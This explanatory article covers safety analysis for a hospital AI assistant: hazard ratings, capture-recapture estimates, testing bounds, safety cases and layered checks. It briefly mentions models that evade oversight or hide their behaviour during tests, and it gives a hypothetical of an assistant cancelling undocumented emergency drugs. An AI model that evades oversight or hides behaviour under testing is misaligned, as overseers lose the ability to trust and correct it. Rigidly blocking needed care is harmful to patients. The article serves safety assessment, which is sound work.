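| Summarise a hospital stay | Omits that doctors stopped a blood thinner after a bleed, so the family doctor restarts it | Catastrophic | A doctor signs the summary, and a pharmacist compares the list of medicines with the record | 3 | 2 |
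| Propose a medication order | Tenfold overdose | Catastrophic | A doctor signs the order, and a pharmacist checks it | 3 | 2 |
| Translate a consent form | Omits a risk of infertility, and the patient agrees to the operation | Critical | None: nobody on the ward reads the language | 2 | 2 |

The consent form's rating is the least obvious of these. Its worst outcome is less severe than death, but no second person can spot the mistake. The control categories don't fit this case exactly, because they describe software that controls equipment or informs an operator, but here the patient decides. Category 2 is a cautious choice. If a qualified interpreter read every translation and a doctor then asked the patient to explain the risks back, the hospital could justify category 3 and an index of 3.

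The rating for medication orders depends on what the assistant has permission to do:

| What the assistant does | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a dose in a reply, as one of several things the doctor considers | 4 | 3 |
| Prepares an order that a doctor must sign and a pharmacist must check | 3 | 2 |
| Places the order itself, though a pharmacist can still stop it | 2 | 1 |
| Sends the dose straight to an infusion pump, with no further check | 1 | 1 |

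When the hospital lets the assistant place orders itself, the index goes from 2 to 1, even if the model is the same and makes no more mistakes. The standard then also requires an analysis of the code, and Nagy and Sivapragasam found such analysis largely uninformative for a trained network. Keeping the doctor's signature is much easier than meeting that requirement.

However, the signature has to be a real check. A doctor who signs 60 orders in ten minutes spends an average of ten seconds on each, and an honest analyst would rate that arrangement as category 2. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that human oversight weakens where staff don't feel safe to disagree with an AI system.

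They also give an example from intensive care that the hazard team should consider. Nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they give a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to give it and write the prescription himself or herself later. If the assistant cancelled any drug that had no written prescription, it would follow the hospital's written procedure but could still harm a patient.

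### Estimating what all the lists miss

The bed manager's use of the drafts suggests that there may be other functions that no team has found. Capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to count fish, gives a rough estimate of how many. If one team finds *a* functions, another finds *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *ab*/*c*

With invented numbers, suppose the complete lists contain 24 functions from capability testing and 18 from hazard analysis, with 12 in common. The estimated total is

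24 × 18 / 12 = 36

The two teams have found 30 different functions between them, so about six would be missing.

Now suppose the team listing uses finds 20 functions and shares 15 with the hazard team's list of 18. The estimated total is then 20 × 18 / 15 = 24, which must be too low because the hospital already knows of 30. Both teams probably relied on the same ward staff, so they tended to find and miss the same functions, which made the overlap too large.

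A second invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose the assistant has 60 functions, 30 obvious and 30 obscure, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team finds 27, with 19.5 in common, and the formula gives an estimated total of about 37. The teams would conclude that together they had missed about three functions, when they had missed about 25.

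The estimate can also be too high if each team is good at finding the functions that the other usually misses, because the overlap will be small. Suppose the first team has an 80% chance of finding each of 30 functions and a 10% chance of finding each of the other 30, while the second team's chances are reversed. The expected overlap is 4.8, and the formula gives about 152 functions instead of 60. The three approaches differ partly in which functions they tend to find, so comparing two teams that use the same mix of methods would be more informative than comparing a capability test with a hazard analysis.

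### How the estimate performed in software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it. Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested the method in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, using requirements documents with known defects that professionals at NASA had inspected in 1994 and 1995. They formed every possible team from the available inspectors and compared six versions of the estimate with the true number of defects.

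The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough to use, and even the best version for three was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, the recommended versions, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, were typically off by 5% to 16%. A hospital with three teams would therefore have one too few for the method to be useful.

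El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, reached a more favourable conclusion about small teams by asking a different question. They simulated 1,000 inspections under each of 48 conditions and checked whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting the document again. The version they recommended was Chapman's:

*N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*c* + 1) − 1

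For the hospital's lists of 24 and 18, this gives 35.5 instead of 36. Its main advantage is that it works when the lists share no entries, where the simpler formula would divide by zero.

Chapman's version was still inaccurate when some defects were much harder to find than others. In two such conditions, its typical estimates were 27% and 53% too low. But when the goal was to find at least 57% of the defects, in 39 of the 48 conditions it led to the right decision more often than never inspecting twice did. In some of those 39, it still led to the wrong decision most of the time.

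The hospital could reasonably use the estimate in the same way, holding another round of listing if it suggests that many functions are missing. A low estimate would be a poor reason to stop. Experience of using the method on real projects is also limited. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most software engineering studies of the method had evaluated it, and that the field still needed experience of applying it.

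### When to stop testing

Before release, the hospital may care more about the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure than about the number of missing functions. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate of this chance, which divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of sessions observed. If ten kinds of failure each appeared once in 2,000 trial sessions, the estimated chance is 10/2,000, or 0.5%.

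A tester who recalculates this after every session and stops as soon as the result looks good may stop on a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it.

The bound works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that at least 1% of sessions will reveal a new kind of failure. At the highest stake, each session without one multiplies the gambler's money by 1.01, and each session with one reduces it by 99%. As with e-values, a large payout is evidence against the claim. Reaching $20, which would be strong evidence, takes about 300 consecutive sessions without a new kind of failure. Li and colleagues spread the money over bets that start at different times, so that new kinds of failure found early in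 testing don't permanently ruin the gambler.

In Li and colleagues' comparison on records of real sessions with coding agents, this method gave tighter bounds than the versions of the older estimate they tested. It requires test sessions that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. The hospital would also have to decide what counts as a new kind of failure, such as whether an omitted blood thinner and an omitted test result are one kind or two.

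The bound also does not account for severity. Even if a hospital shows that fewer than 1% of sessions will reveal something new, the first new failure could kill a patient. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For failures that rare and serious, the hospital has to rely on limiting what the assistant can do.

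### Combining the lists in a safety case

Habli and colleagues propose a structure that can accommodate all three lists. They call it the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It is a template for a safety case, and it links four arguments:

1. **Ethics.** The hospital argues that it has shared the benefits and risks fairly. Doctors save typing time, for instance, while patients who need a translated form bear a risk that others do not.
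2. **The whole system.** The hospital argues that the assistant, the records software and the staff are safe together, both within the intended conditions and outside them. The list of uses helps to define those conditions, and the hazard analysis shows what could go wrong.
3. **A model for a specific purpose.** If the supplier has adapted the assistant to one task, such as looking up the hospital's drug guidelines, this argument covers how well it meets the safety requirements for that task.
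4. **The general-purpose model.** This covers abilities that are worrying in any setting, such as evading oversight. The evidence comes mainly from capability tests, independent audits and attempts to make the model misbehave.

The links between the arguments let a reviewer trace a technical requirement back to a possible injury. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden large changes in dose can be dangerous. The original system recommended such changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers retrained the system with a penalty for these changes, which reduced the figure to 8%.

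The hypothetical hospital couldn't copy that remedy, because another company owns the model it uses. It could still write the same safety requirement and enforce it with a separate program that blocks sudden changes in dose.

The BIG argument also calls for a separate justification of the hazard list, explaining how the team generated, reviewed and updated the list. The hospital could report its capture-recapture estimate there, along with the reasons to distrust it.

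Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that organisations adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. A safety case can also become mere paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. Habli and colleagues illustrate parts of their argument with different systems, such as a dressing robot or a satellite that detects wildfires, and they call for case studies of actual AI systems. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) builds on the argument to address organisations that, like the hospital, put a closed-source model into a safety-critical setting.

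### Layers of protection

Habli and colleagues treat a model's built-in safeguards as one of several protections, alongside others in the surrounding system and in society. For the system's protections, they borrow designs from aviation. A monitor can block an extreme output, a switch can hand control to a simpler program, and several different components can vote on an answer.

For medication orders, the hospital could add a program that rejects any dose above a fixed limit, followed by the doctor's signature and the pharmacist's check. Suppose each of these misses one dangerous order in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss

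1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

But the doctor's and pharmacist's checks may not be independent. If the assistant's summary omits a patient's kidney failure, and both the doctor and the pharmacist rely on that summary, they will probably make the same mistake. Their checks then count as one, and the figure rises to about one in 100. The hospital can restore some independence by having the pharmacist work from the original laboratory results.

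Text is harder to monitor than doses. Habli and colleagues point out that a monitor often has no correct answer to compare with an AI component's output. A program can compare the medicines in a draft with the pharmacy's records, but has little to check a phrase like "recovering well" against.

Sometimes the best protection against an error is not to use the model for that task. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* examined 25 German summaries, which had an average of 2.84 mistakes each. The model got the patient's age wrong in a third of them, and the proposed remedy was to calculate the age beforehand and give it to the model.

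Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, also recommend several layers for AI agents, including supervision of the model, controls on its tools and access, independent verification and monitoring during use. They base this on recent incidents in which safety failures arose across more than one layer. Such incidents give the hospital a reason to test the layers together as well as separately.

### What should reopen the list

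Habli and colleagues describe a safety case as something that has to change with the system and its surroundings. Four kinds of event should make the hospital return to its lists:

| Event | What may have changed | What to do again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Abilities, refusals and common errors | Run the capability tests on both versions and recheck the hazard analysis |
| A new tool or permission | The actions the assistant can take, and who can stop them | Analyse each new action and reassign control categories |
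| A new group of users | What people ask for, and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone | Interview the new users and review severity |
| An incident or near miss | What the hospital knows about its own list | Add the function, rate it and find out why each team missed it |

Adding a new group of users is the easiest of these changes to overlook, because the hospital may only have to create some logins. If the emergency department gets access, its staff may rely every night on the system's triage advice, which the testers had noted only as an ability.

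After an incident, the hospital should examine other functions as well as the one that went wrong. When it learns that the bed manager draws conclusions from a draft summary, it should ask whether nurses do the same with a proposed order, for example by preparing the drug before a doctor has signed the order.

### Who does which part

The model's developer is best placed to test for abilities that are dangerous in any setting, because it can remove safeguards, train the model further and compare versions. Habli and colleagues think developers should show with high confidence that a model doesn't hide its behaviour during tests or undermine oversight. They would postpone assessing safety risk until someone has defined where the model will be used.

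The hospital is responsible for that assessment, together with the supplier that built the assistant if that is a separate company. The hospital knows that nobody on the ward reads a patient's language and that the pharmacist goes home at six, so it should list the uses, lead the hazard analysis, assign the ratings and test the assistant on its own records. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, gives similar advice to medical device manufacturers that use general-purpose models. It says they should evaluate the model for their own intended use, involve clinicians and patient representatives, and define clearly who is responsible for which risks.

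Neither side can do its part without information from the other. The hospital needs from the developer:

- test results, with the prompts, tools and number of attempts behind them;
- known weaknesses, such as a tendency to leave things out;
- access for its own testing;
- notice before the model changes, and a description of what is different.

The developer needs to know what the hospital uses the model for, which permissions the assistant has, and what has gone wrong. Reports from hospitals, with patients' details removed, would help the developer keep its list of known weaknesses up to date. If three hospitals reported omitted blood thinners, the developer could warn the others before they had similar incidents.

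The contract should cover these exchanges, because the hospital will have little bargaining power once its wards depend on the assistant. The most useful clause may be one that keeps the old model version available for a few weeks after a new one is released. The hospital could then have both versions summarise the same 200 old records, and have a pharmacist compare the lists of medicines before any patient goes home with a letter written by the new version.
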